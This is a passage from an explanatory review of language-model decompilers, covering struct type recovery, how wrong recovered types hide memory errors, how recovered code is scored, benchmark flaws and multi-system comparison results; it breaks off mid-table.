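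LOHRE also stores its findings for each binary and reuses them when another function seems to use the same struct. Unlike ReSym and Idioms, it can combine evidence from functions with no calls between them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues tested LOHRE on 4,280 functions from 33 Windows 11 system files, mostly services that other programs call remotely. The table shows the share of structs whose layout was recovered correctly, and the RealType results are averaged over O0 to O3.

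| System | RealType | Windows services |
|---|---|---|
| LOHRE | 57.85% | 35.6% |
| LOHRE without running the code | 19.28% | 9.2% |
| LOHRE without stored findings | 41.03% | 10.0% |
| LOHRE with full execution traces instead of summaries | 30.33% | 14.3% |
| ReSym | 23.40% | 13.3% |
| Idioms | 13.85% | 2.2% |

Without execution, LOHRE did worse than ReSym, which uses a much smaller and older model. DeepSeek may have seen some of RealType's source code in training, but that can't explain most of LOHRE's advantage, because the version without execution also used DeepSeek. The workflow also mattered. Claude Code, a general coding agent, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same analysis and emulation tools and got 40.1% of structs right at O3, compared with 56.1% for LOHRE.

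The Idioms results for RealType were published by Dramko and colleagues, whose scoring counts a struct as wrong if the surrounding code can't be matched to the source. LOHRE does not write function bodies, so its scoring must work differently. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since Idioms got only 13.3% of structs right at O0 when Dramko and colleagues scored parameters alone, which don't need such matching.

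LOHRE takes an average of 401 seconds per function, compared with 1.9 for Idioms, though the model calls cost only about $0.03. Emulation failed in 16.2% of the RealType cases, mostly because of problems such as missing libraries, and LOHRE then had to rely on the pseudocode alone. How far a function runs can also be misleading, because 9.7% of wrong types made the function run further, for instance into a long error-handling routine. If no function accesses a field at the end of a struct, running the code may not reveal that the field exists.

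### How wrong types hide memory errors

Finding a memory error usually means comparing how much a program writes with how much room there is, and the recovered types supply the second number. Suppose the shop's program stores a note with each order:

```c
struct order {
    char note[16];
    int total;
};
```

The program copies up to 20 bytes of the customer's text into the 16-byte field `note`, so the last four can overwrite `total` and change the price. If a tool finds no access to `total` in the functions it analyses, it may recover a single field, `char note[20]`, and the copy will appear to fit. If it instead recovered `note` as only 12 bytes, a safe 16-byte copy would look like a vulnerability.

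The size of the whole struct matters too. The binary might reserve memory for an order with `malloc(20)`, which a model could rewrite as `malloc(sizeof(struct order))`. If the model has invented an extra four-byte field, the recovered program reserves 24 bytes. A 24-byte write would then overflow the memory in the original but fit in the recovered program, so even AddressSanitizer would report no error when run on the recovered program.

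A field's width determines when its value wraps around. If `count` is a two-byte unsigned field, storing 65,537 in it leaves 1. A program that reserves memory for `count` items but then copies all 65,537 would write far past the end of that memory. The same code looks correct if the decompiled version declares `count` as a four-byte `int`.

Recovered types also need to be consistent between functions. Idioms writes new definitions for every function, so the same struct can have a length field at offset 8 in one function and at offset 12 in another. An analyst who follows the length from one function to the other would be looking at two different parts of memory. Cui and colleagues warn that guessing types one function at a time leads to such conflicts.

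## How is recovered code scored, and what do the scores miss?

Recovered code can compile, read well and pass its tests even if a struct in it has the wrong size, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 recent papers on recovering source code with language models. Eleven of the papers report re-executability, but most of the other measures appear in only one or two. Kohli and colleagues also scored 45,000 test cases on seven measures and found that most of the scores were only loosely related. The highest correlation, 0.78, was between compiling together with a test program and passing the tests, partly because code has to compile before it can pass.

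### Similarity to the original source

Edit similarity compares two pieces of code as text. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and usually divides by the length of the longer one:

```
edit similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text
```

The central line of `total_cost` has 41 characters. Here it is with two possible recoveries:

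```c
total += items[i].price * items[i].count;   /* original */
total += items[i].price + items[i].count;   /*  1 edit:  0.98, wrong */
t += a[i].p * a[i].c;                       /* 22 edits: 0.46, right */
```

The wrong line scores twice as high as the right one, because one changed operator costs far less than several shortened names.

CodeBLEU tries to take account of how code works. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted sum of four scores:

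```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × tree match + δ × data-flow match
```

- BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short sequences of tokens the two texts share.
- Weighted BLEU compares single tokens and gives keywords such as `int` five times the weight of other tokens.
- Tree match is the share of subtrees in the original's syntax tree that also appear in the recovered code's tree. It ignores the leaves, which hold details such as variable names.
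- Data-flow match is the share of the original's links between variables, such as "this value comes from that variable", that also appear in the recovered code.

In an example from Ren and colleagues, a function should return an average but returns a different variable. It scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the tree match, but the data-flow match detects the mistake. The data-flow match would miss the error in the version of `total_cost` that adds instead of multiplying, because `total` still gets its value from the same variables. The tree match doesn't change either, because the operator is a leaf of the syntax tree. Papers may also weight the parts differently. Ren and colleagues give each part a weight of 0.25 in their worked example, while *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes a version that gives the tree and data-flow matches 0.4 each.

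CodeBLEU is a weak guide to whether code is correct. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026) used 141 tasks in Dart, a language used for phone apps, to compare the best CodeBLEU score among a model's answers with how likely the model was to pass the tests within ten attempts. The rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

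Measures meant to capture meaning can do worse. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (Yoda, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied CodeScore, a measure based on a language model, to recovered versions of 318 router programs. Only 13.9% of the outputs compiled, yet the median CodeScore was 0.97 out of 1. The paper also proposes a "behavioural similarity" score, based on searching the code for typical bugs and comparing its library calls with the original's, without running the code. On this measure, 700 outputs that did not compile scored at least 0.8.

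### Readability

The Relative Readability Index, or R2I, scores code from 0 to 1 so that different versions of the same decompiled code can be compared. In *R2I*, Eom, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that it matched people's preferences well in a user survey. R2I first repairs malformed code so that a parser can read it. It then builds a syntax tree, extracts 31 features and combines them into a weighted score. Because the score is relative, values from separate comparisons can't be ranked directly against each other.

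When Tan and colleagues used R2I to evaluate SK2Decompile, R2I's parser often failed on code with programmer-defined types and functions. This skewed the results towards simpler programs, so they changed the procedure. Kohli and colleagues report the R2I of a model's output minus that of the pseudocode, so a positive number means the model made the code easier to read.

R2I does not measure behaviour, so the faulty `total_cost` would score about as well as the correct one. Readability can fall as code becomes more correct. When Kohli and colleagues gave a model one round of compiler errors to fix, the share of functions that passed their tests rose by about a quarter, but the readability gain shrank by 18%. They attribute this to defensive code that the model added to make its output compile.

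Some teams use a language model as the judge. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a model compare pairs of outputs on 12 criteria, such as clear control flow and meaningful names, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model's judgments agreed well with those of human experts, but the check involved only two people and 30 samples. Liu and colleagues have a model score names, types and structure separately, so that a strength in one area can't hide a weakness in another. Both teams give the judge the original source code, which an analyst would not have.

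### Compiling

Recompilability is cheap to measure, but papers differ in what they compile. A function may compile by itself and fail when other code calls it. Suppose a model writes `total_cost(int n, struct item *items)`, with the parameters in the wrong order. The function is valid C, but a test program that passes the array first no longer fits it. Kohli and colleagues therefore measure both cases, and the three rates always fall in this order:

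```
passes the tests ≤ compiles with its caller ≤ compiles alone
```

Researchers have found that models are better at writing code that compiles than at recovering the right parameters, a weakness that the usual recompilability rate hides.

Code can also compile despite an error that appears only at run time. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini replaced a call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory` with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error`, which did not exist. Compilers only warn about a missing function when building a shared library, so the code compiled but failed when run. In the Dart study, the test program calls each function with specific types, so code that compiles must at least have the right parameters. Still, only 21% to 23% of the outputs that compiled passed the tests.

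### Passing tests

In their paper on Decompile-Bench, Tan and colleagues define a recovered function *d* as re-executable if it always gives the same output as the source function *s*:

```
s(x) = d(x)   for every input x
```

Nobody can run every input, so what papers actually report is closer to the formula that Zhang and Li give for CoDe-R:

```
re-executability = (1/N) × Σ (1 if function i compiles and passes its tests, otherwise 0)
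```

When a model makes several attempts at each function, papers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If *c* out of *n* attempts pass, the estimate for that function is:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts fail. If two out of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The higher figure is useful only to an analyst who can tell which of the five attempts is right. Results also vary from run to run. In one of Abualazm and colleagues' experiments, a model solved an average of 4.8 tasks per run over five runs. It solved 15 different tasks at least once, but only one in all five runs.

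Most published scores come from two test sets, HumanEval-Decompile and ExeBench. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced HumanEval-Decompile, a C version of HumanEval's 164 problems with assertions that check the output for particular inputs. Each problem is a single function that needs only the standard C library. ExeBench contains 6.56 million C functions from real projects on GitHub. For functions that can run, a generator creates inputs that fit the parameter types and records what the original returns. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of LLM4Decompile that works from assembly scored 45.4% on HumanEval-Decompile and 18.0% on ExeBench.

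### When correct code fails the tests

Part of that gap may come from flaws in ExeBench. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) found nine, three of which can make a correct answer fail. The percentages below are for `test_real`, a set of 2,134 test functions with dependencies from real projects.

- **Parameter order (11.5%).** An x86-64 processor receives whole numbers and floating-point numbers in separate registers. `f(int a, float b)` and `f(float b, int a)` can therefore compile to identical instructions, but the test accepts only the original order.
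- **Unused parameters (7.4%).** If a function ignores one of its three parameters, the optimised code may show only two. A model that writes two parameters has followed the code correctly, but the test passes three values.
- **Constants (16.3% at O2).** A compiler often stores floating-point constants and lookup tables outside the function. ExeBench's assembly contains only their addresses, so the model has to guess the values.

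A complete binary usually contains the missing information, because it includes the stored data and the calls made by other functions. Ashok and colleagues added both to the input and wrote new tests that accept a function with or without its unused parameters. These changes raised the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the affected x86-64 functions by 17 to 20 percentage points.

ExeBench has other flaws that make the scores too high or unreliable. About 27% of the functions in its `test_real` split are trivial, with at most two lines of code or a single return statement. Shypula and colleagues also found that the benchmark's stored outputs often didn't match what its reference functions returned when run.

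A test can also reward a model for using information that a stripped binary would not contain. Abualazm and colleagues gave a model Dart functions with their names and related clues, and it solved 42 of 154 tasks. Without the names and clues it solved only 7, although the instructions and types were the same. A model given a name like `is_prime` could write the function without reading the assembly. This result comes from a single training run.

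### Running the code inside the original program

Coverage equivalence avoids the need to write tests for each function. Gao and colleagues applied it to 23,400 functions from 130 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. It works in three steps:

1. Replace the function in the program with a separately compiled copy of its original source. Run the program on a saved set of inputs and record how often each branch goes each way.
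2. Replace it with the recovered version and run the same inputs.
3. Accept the recovered version only if all the counts are identical.

This can catch errors that a simple input-output test misses, such as a wrong value in a global variable that another function checks later. But it depends on the saved inputs and misses wrong values that don't affect any branch. If the shop's program prints the total without comparing it with anything, the faulty `total_cost` could put the wrong price on every invoice and still pass.

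### Decompile-Diverge: searching for new inputs

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* presents Decompile-Diverge, a benchmark that compares what each function does on newly generated inputs:

1. For each original function, it writes a driver, a small program that turns the bytes of a file into arguments for the function.
2. A fuzzer, AFL++, runs the original for five or ten minutes and collects inputs that reach different parts of the code.
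3. The recovered function takes the original's place and runs on exactly the same inputs.
4. One build uses AddressSanitizer to detect crashes and hangs. A second build compares the return value, the memory that the function wrote and the program's global variables.

A recovered function counts as a match if none of the fuzzer's inputs reveals a difference from the original. The match rate is an upper bound on true agreement, because the comparison leaves out the heap, the stack and the processor's registers, and the fuzzer may have missed an input that would expose an error. On the benchmark's vulnerable functions, its inputs reached only 74% of branches on average.

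### A worked example: decode6

ExeBench contains a function called `decode6` that converts a position in a sequence, `v`, into *x* and *y* coordinates on a grid. The grid is divided into vertical bands of six columns, and the last band takes whatever columns are left. With clearer names, the function works like this:

```c
band = v / (6 * height);            /* which band is v in? */
last = (width - 4) / 6;             /* number of the last band */
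cols = 6;
if (band >= last) {
    band = last;
    cols = width - 6 * last;        /* the columns that are left */
}
rest = v - band * height * 6;       /* position within the band */
*x = band * 6 + rest % cols;
*y = height - 1 - rest / cols;
```

The number 6 is the width of every band before the last, while `cols` is the width of the current band. SK2Decompile's version uses a single variable, `r`, for both. It starts at 6 and changes to the width of the last band when `v` falls in that band. The code then also uses the new value to skip over the earlier bands.

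The table shows both versions for `v` = 100 on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high. Division discards the remainder, and "mod" gives it.

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Band | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2 | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2 |
| Last band | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 |
| Columns in this band | 16 − 6 × 2 = 4 | 16 − 6 × 2 = 4, so `r` is now 4 |
| Position within the band | 100 − 2 × 8 × **6** = 4 | 100 − 2 × 8 × **4** = 36 |
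| *x* | 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12 | 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8 |
| *y* | 8 − 1 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6), and the recovered version returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid. If the program used these coordinates to write to an array, it could write to the wrong part of memory.

SK2Decompile's version passed all ten of ExeBench's tests for this function because none of them reaches the last band. In the other bands, `r` stays at 6 and the two versions do the same thing. SK2Decompile's version matched the original on 70 of Decompile-Diverge's 100 inputs.

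LLM4Decompile's version also passed all ten tests, and matched on 66 of the 100 inputs. It multiplies to find where the last band starts and checks whether `v` is at least that large, instead of dividing `v` to find its band. The two checks are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but on a very large grid the product doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to a negative number. The code then wrongly places `v` = 0 in the last band. The example in the paper has ten billion columns, which a real program might never use, whereas SK2Decompile's mistake appears on a small, ordinary grid. The pseudocode from Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100 inputs.

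### How often test-passing code behaves differently

Decompile-Diverge tested LLM4Decompile, SK2Decompile, Idioms, DeGPT, AutoDecompiler, Nova, SLaDe and the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, along with Ghidra and Hex-Rays. GLM-5.2 both refined pseudocode and translated assembly, and DeGPT ran with a newer Qwen model instead of GPT-3.5.

On the existing test sets, 12,133 recovered functions passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of them behaved differently from the original on at least one of the new inputs. In 77% of these cases, the function gave a wrong result without crashing, so an analyst would have had no obvious sign of a problem. SymDec's symbolic comparison found a similar rate, 4.5%, in a separate experiment.

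The rate reached 13% for Nova on HumanEval-Decompile and 8% for LLM4Decompile on ExeBench. Among rule-based decompilers, it was 5% for Hex-Rays on ExeBench and 1% for Ghidra. Fuzzing also missed some errors. Of 15,379 functions checked both ways, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched the original on every fuzzed input.

Decompile-Diverge found no difference from the original in most of the code that passed the supplied tests. Passing them is therefore fairly good evidence that a single short function behaves like the original. At an error rate of 5%, though, a program with 1,000 functions would contain about 50 incorrect functions that its tests didn't catch.

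### Results on real projects

The developers also built two test sets. One has 291 functions from open-source GitHub libraries that come without tests for individual functions. The other has 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 94 projects, along with inputs that trigger the vulnerabilities. The table shows percentages of all functions in each set. "Differs" means the recovered code compiled but behaved differently from the original, and "crash lost" means an input that crashes the original no longer crashes the recovered version.

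| System | GitHub: compiles | GitHub: matches | GitHub: differs | Vulnerable: compiles | Vulnerable: matches | Vulnerable: differs | Vulnerable: crash lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 28 | 64 | 38 | 17 | 9 |
| DeGPT with Qwen, refining Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 5 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 | 23 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
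| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 9 | 31 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41 | 28 | 13 | 23 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

On the GitHub functions, LLM4Decompile raised the share of Ghidra's output that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%, so the two measures rank the tools in opposite orders. LLM4Decompile produced matching code for 42 functions where Ghidra had not, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had got right.

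Ghidra and LLM4Decompile also failed in different ways. Nearly all of Ghidra's failures on these functions were compiler errors, which are easy to notice. About a third of the LLM4Decompile functions that compiled behaved differently from the original, which a compiler does not detect.

### Vulnerabilities that disappear

For 25 of the vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile's output no longer crashed where the original did. That is 8.7% of all the vulnerable functions, and about one in seven of the 183 that compiled. An analyst who fuzzed this code could conclude that the original program was safe. Ghidra's output never lost a crash, and Hex-Rays's lost three. When GLM-5.2 worked from assembly, its output lost the crash in 11 of the 66 functions that compiled.

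A decompiled function can keep the crash and still be wrong elsewhere. In another 10 of LLM4Decompile's functions, the crash remained but the code returned a different result or left different values in global variables. A check that only looked for crashes would have accepted these functions.

LLM4Decompile still did better than Ghidra on this set, matching the original for 38% of the functions compared with 27%, because so little of Ghidra's output compiled. Some of Ghidra's failures came from missing declarations, as in the Decaf tests, and didn't show whether the logic was right. To separate these failures from errors in logic, the developers added declarations for the placeholder types and names in the Ghidra and Hex-Rays output, without changing any function bodies. They then looked at 114 vulnerable functions where a refinement model's version differed from the original or didn't reproduce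 its crash. The rule-based decompiler's version matched the original in 71 of these cases, already differed in 27, and still didn't compile in 16.

### Invented details

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* attributes many of these differences to details that models invent where the decompiler's output leaves something visibly unknown. A model that rewrites `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, the four bytes at offset 40, as something like `order->total` has to supply a struct and a field, and the binary may not contain enough information to confirm either.

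The developers looked for fields, types and function calls whose names appeared in neither the original source nor the decompiler's output. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such a name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. Among the vulnerable functions, the figures were 59% and 31%.

The association is strong, but it doesn't prove that the invented details cause the errors. A model is more likely to invent names when a function uses many complicated types, and such functions are also harder to recover for other reasons. The gap remained when the developers compared functions of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

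The label "invented" is also broad. When the developers checked 60 flagged outputs by hand, only 12% of the new names referred to something with no counterpart in the original or the pseudocode. The others renamed or replaced something real, most often by calling a standard library function instead of a project's own macro. Such a replacement can be harmless, or it can remove a check that the macro performed.

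The 20% figure shows that models also make mistakes without inventing anything, as in both `decode6` errors. SK2Decompile merged two values into one variable, and LLM4Decompile replaced a division with a multiplication that looked equivalent. Neither error added a new field, type or function call, so a tool that searched only for invented names would have missed both.

### The case for conservative editing

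DeGPT edits the pseudocode in place instead of rewriting it. With Qwen, it removed only 16% of the decompiler's placeholder names and types, while the other refinement systems removed at least 40%. Its results stayed close to Ghidra's, with 69% of the GitHub functions matching the original, and no vulnerable function stopped crashing. Its output compiled no more often than Ghidra's. The benefit of such an editor is easier reading, which Decompile-Diverge doesn't measure.

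GLM-5.2, the most cautious of the systems that rewrote whole functions, matched the original for 71% of the GitHub functions, fairly close to the 78% for its starting point, Hex-Rays. So the loss of agreement varies between language models and depends on how freely each one rewrites the code.

Decompile-Diverge's comparison between systems is less reliable than its comparison between tests and behaviour. In its evaluation, AutoDecompiler worked from assembly and passed the supplied tests on only 1% of HumanEval-Decompile, whereas AutoDecompiler's developers reported 94% or more from IDA's pseudocode. The gap probably reflects differences in the input and in how the benchmark inserts the recovered code, as well as the model's limits. Decompile-Diverge also left out several other systems because too little of their software was public. It didn't test CHISEL or SymDec either, which look for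 differences in behaviour during repair and so should make fewer of the errors it detects.

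## How close does recovered code come to the original source?

Recovered code can resemble the original in its behavior, in the machine instructions it compiles to, or in its text, and no current system is best at all three. In an October 2026 comparison by Kohli and colleagues, the system that produced correct behavior most often passed the tests for 58% of C functions. Only 22% of its functions compiled to the same instructions as the original, and its text resembled the source less than that of four other systems.

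### Eight systems on 45,000 binaries

Kohli and colleagues took 500 C functions of widely varying difficulty from ExeBench. They compiled each one for nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels (O0 to O3, and Os, which optimises for small code). They made a stripped and an unstripped copy of every build, giving 45,000 test cases.

Three of the eight systems, Nova, SCCDEC and the end-to-end version of LLM4Decompile, translate assembly. SCCDEC compiles its first draft and uses the result as a worked example for a second attempt. The other five systems refine Ghidra's pseudocode. One of these, FidelityGPT, looks for places where the decompiler has distorted the code and corrects them using a database of known distortions. FidelityGPT, DeGPT and Agent4Decompile need a general-purpose model to generate code, and all three used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters.

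The first three columns below give shares of all functions. The next three give similarity to the source, from 0 to 1, and the last gives the change in readability relative to Ghidra's pseudocode.

| System | Compiles with its caller | Passes tests | Same machine code | Text | Syntax tree | Data flow | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.52 | +0.05 |
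| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra | 42% | 26% | 14% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | 30% | 25% | 10% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.53 | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | 18% | 7% | 6% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.39 | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | −0.47 |
| Nova | 9% | 3% | 3% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 | −0.29 |

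Agent4Decompile does best on compiling, behaviour and machine code, but its output is hardly more readable than the pseudocode it starts from. FidelityGPT improves readability the most, and SK2Decompile comes closest to the source in text and syntax. Agent4Decompile's lead is partly due to feedback, since it is the only one of the eight that receives compiler errors and failed test results while it works.

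The "same machine code" column reports the strictest test. Kohli and colleagues recompiled each function with the original compiler and settings and compared its bytes with the original's, ignoring addresses that the linker fills in later. SK2Decompile has more than half as many matches as passes, and Agent4Decompile has less than two-fifths as many. Test-guided repair seems to produce a lot of code that works but differs from what the programmer wrote, such as the sorting function that Agent4Decompile rebuilt as six compare-and-swap steps.

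The similarity scores are harder to interpret. Nova recovered 37% of the links between variables, although only 3% of the functions it produced worked. The five systems that refine pseudocode all score between 0.52 and 0.55 on data flow, while their pass rates range from 25% to 58%.

### Wrong signatures

Kohli and colleagues found that functions with wrong parameters can still compile in isolation, so compile rates for isolated functions don't reflect these errors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o removed a floating-point parameter that the function did not appear to use, and the existing calls then passed too many arguments.

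Compiler feedback helps if the function is compiled together with the code that calls it. Kohli and colleagues tried this with Gemma 4 on 50 of the functions, compiled for x86-64 at O0 and O2. After one round of error messages, the share that compiled with the caller rose from 56% to 74%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 47% to 59%. But this assumes that the correct way to call the function is already known, and an analyst with a stripped binary would have to work that out from the callers' machine code.

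Some of these failures may come from the flaws that Ashok and colleagues found in ExeBench's tests, and not from the model.

### What stripping and optimisation change

Stripping the binaries made little difference to how the recovered code behaved. Agent4Decompile passed 59% of the tests with symbols and 58% without, and FidelityGPT passed 35% both times. SK2Decompile and DeGPT did very slightly better on the stripped binaries.

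The weaker systems lost more when symbols were removed, mostly in readability. With symbols, the version of LLM4Decompile that refines pseudocode improved readability by 0.19. Without symbols, the improvement was 0.01, and the pass rate fell from 29% to 23%. The difference may be because LLM4Decompile's developers worked with unstripped binaries, while SK2Decompile's developers worked with stripped ones.

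Tests on single functions from ExeBench probably underestimate how much stripping hinders an analyst. Kohli and colleagues found information about called functions for only 12% of the 50 functions in the smaller experiment, so stripping had few names to remove. A function in a large program may call a dozen others, and their names are often the best clue to its purpose.

Optimisation has a larger effect on behaviour. Agent4Decompile's pass rate fell from 64% at O0 to 54% at O3, and SK2Decompile's fell from 42% to 30%. About half or more of each drop came between O0 and O1. Os results were close to O2 results because the two levels apply mostly the same transformations.

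By contrast, exact matches in machine code became more common with optimisation. Agent4Decompile matched the original bytes for 10% of functions at O0 and 25% at O3, while SK2Decompile rose from 13% to 20%. This is probably because unoptimised code preserves accidental details of the source, such as an extra temporary variable that gets its own place on the stack. An optimising compiler removes many of these details, which makes the original source harder to recover but lets more versions of it compile to the same instructions and count as an exact match.

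### Other processors

The systems that read assembly passed between 22% and 26% of the tests on x86-64, the processor they had trained on. None of them passed more than 7% on any other. Systems that read pseudocode kept most of their performance:

| Processor | Agent4Decompile | FidelityGPT | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 64% | 39% | 39% |
| x86-32 | 68% | 43% | 42% |
| AArch64 (64-bit Arm) | 63% | 36% | 36% |
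| RISC-V, 64-bit | 61% | 32% | 19% |
| MIPS, 32-bit | 66% | 41% | 37% |
| ARMv7-A | 61% | 36% | 35% |
| ARMv8-A, 32-bit | 61% | 37% | 35% |
| ARMv7-M | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| ARMv8-M | 41% | 25% | 28% |

Pseudocode looks much the same for every processor, so a model trained on pseudocode from one can work on pseudocode from another. In the `total_cost` loop, an x86-64 processor can calculate the address of an item's count and read it in one instruction. An Arm processor may need two, with different names and registers. Ghidra can print both as `param_1[iVar2 * 2 + 1]`, so a model trained only on x86-64 pseudocode still recognises the pattern.

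SK2Decompile's pass rate on RISC-V was half its rate on x86-64, and the pseudocode version of LLM4Decompile dropped even more. Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT, which use a general-purpose model, dropped much less. The fine-tuned models may depend more on pseudocode looking exactly as it did in training.

The last two rows of the table cover microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and appliances. They use Thumb-2, a compact instruction set that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit instructions. Agent4Decompile's code compiled with its caller for only 44% of functions on these chips, compared with 66% or more on the other seven processors. About nine in ten of the functions that compiled passed the tests, on microcontrollers and the other processors alike. The main difficulty with Thumb-2 therefore seems to be producing code that fits the rest of the program, and less so getting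 the function's logic right. This matters for security because a lot of firmware runs on these chips and its source is often unavailable.

### C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada

Most decompilers print C, whatever language the programmer used. To find out how much this matters, Kohli and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 translate 50 C functions into five other languages. They compiled the translations at O0 and O2 and stripped them. Gemma 4 then tried to recover each function in its own language and, separately, as equivalent C. The table shows the share that passed the tests after one round of compiler feedback.

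| Language of the source | Recovered in the same language | Recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | – |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |
| Go | 16% | 7% |

This barely shows in the compile rates. Between 94% and 100% of the recovered C++, Go, Rust and Fortran functions compiled. For C++ and Rust, 80% to 88% of the outputs compiled but had signatures that the test program could not call. Suppose `total_cost` took a C++ vector, a list that keeps track of its own length. The binary would show only a pointer to the vector's internal fields, and a model could easily write a valid function that takes a plain pointer instead. The Fortran functions usually ran, but 82% gave the wrong output. Most of the recovered Ada did not compile.

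Recovering the function as C worked better for every language except Go. Go and Rust compilers add code that isn't in the source, such as checks that an array index is in range. Go programs also include a scheduler and a garbage collector. The model had to recognise this extra code and leave it out of the C version, and it usually failed.

Pseudocode also helps less with languages other than C. Working from pseudocode instead of assembly raised the pass rate from 36% to 59% for functions written in C, but only from about 15% to 17% on average for functions written in the other five languages and recovered as C. Ghidra's rules describe the patterns that C compilers produce, so the model has to undo more of its output for other languages.

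Each percentage point in the table represents one output (50 functions at two optimisation levels), so small differences mean little. Translated C functions are also simpler than most real Rust or C++ code, which relies heavily on features C doesn't have, so results on ordinary programs in these languages would probably be worse.

### Functions from real projects

For DecompileBench, Gao and colleagues ran 23,400 x86-64 functions from 130 widely used projects through six rule-based decompilers and seven language models. Five of the language models were general-purpose and rewrote Hex-Rays pseudocode in one attempt, with three examples in the prompt. "Same branches" is the coverage test described earlier, which puts the recovered function back into its program and checks that every branch goes each way as often as before. The figures are averages over five optimisation levels.

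| Decompiler or model | Compiles | Same branches | Same branches, if it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 34.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.3% | 32.9% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.2% | 29.6% | 55% |
| Ghidra | 41.3% | 27.8% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2% | 25.4% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 22.7% | 65% |
| MLM | 31.9% | 20.0% | 63% |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4% | 16.4% | 62% |
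| RetDec | 35.4% | 15.5% | 44% |
| Binary Ninja | 23.8% | 14.5% | 61% |
| angr | 22.1% | 14.0% | 63% |
| dewolf | 21.3% | 11.7% | 55% |

(Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran on a fifth of the functions because of its cost.)

In DecompileBench, no model's code behaved like the original as often as Hex-Rays' did, even though five of the models started from Hex-Rays output. GPT-4o-mini's code compiled almost exactly as often as the Hex-Rays pseudocode, but far more of the code that compiled took different branches from the original. DecompileBench reports in its abstract that models were 52.2% less correct than commercial tools, but that figure is the relative gap between Hex-Rays and one model, MLM, which was built specially for decompilation. GPT-4o's relative gap was 17.2%.

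The models made the code easier to follow. When a language model judged pairs of outputs, MLM earned an average rating of 1581 and Hex-Rays earned 1162. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means MLM would win about 92% of direct comparisons.

Code from rule-based decompilers and code from models also failed to compile for different reasons. Hex-Rays code sometimes wrote to text that it had declared read-only, which GPT-4o fixed by changing the declaration. GPT-4o's own code used a type called `archive_t` without defining it and included a header file that the compiler could not find.

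Hex-Rays matched the original's branches for 52.3% of functions at O0 and 36.1% at O3, so rule-based tools also lose accuracy with optimisation. The models in the table date from 2024 and did not receive compiler errors as feedback. PCodeTrans later showed how much declarations and feedback can improve results from the same starting point.

### How compiling relates to being correct

Changing a model's input can raise compile rates while lowering correctness, or the reverse. *Does Representation Matter?*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 306 ExeBench functions, with ten attempts at each. The models received either disassembly or one of three intermediate languages from the decompiler Binary Ninja. The highest-level intermediate language already contains loops, conditionals and function calls, much like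 pseudocode.

| Model | Disassembly: compiles | Disassembly: passes | High-level: compiles | High-level: passes |
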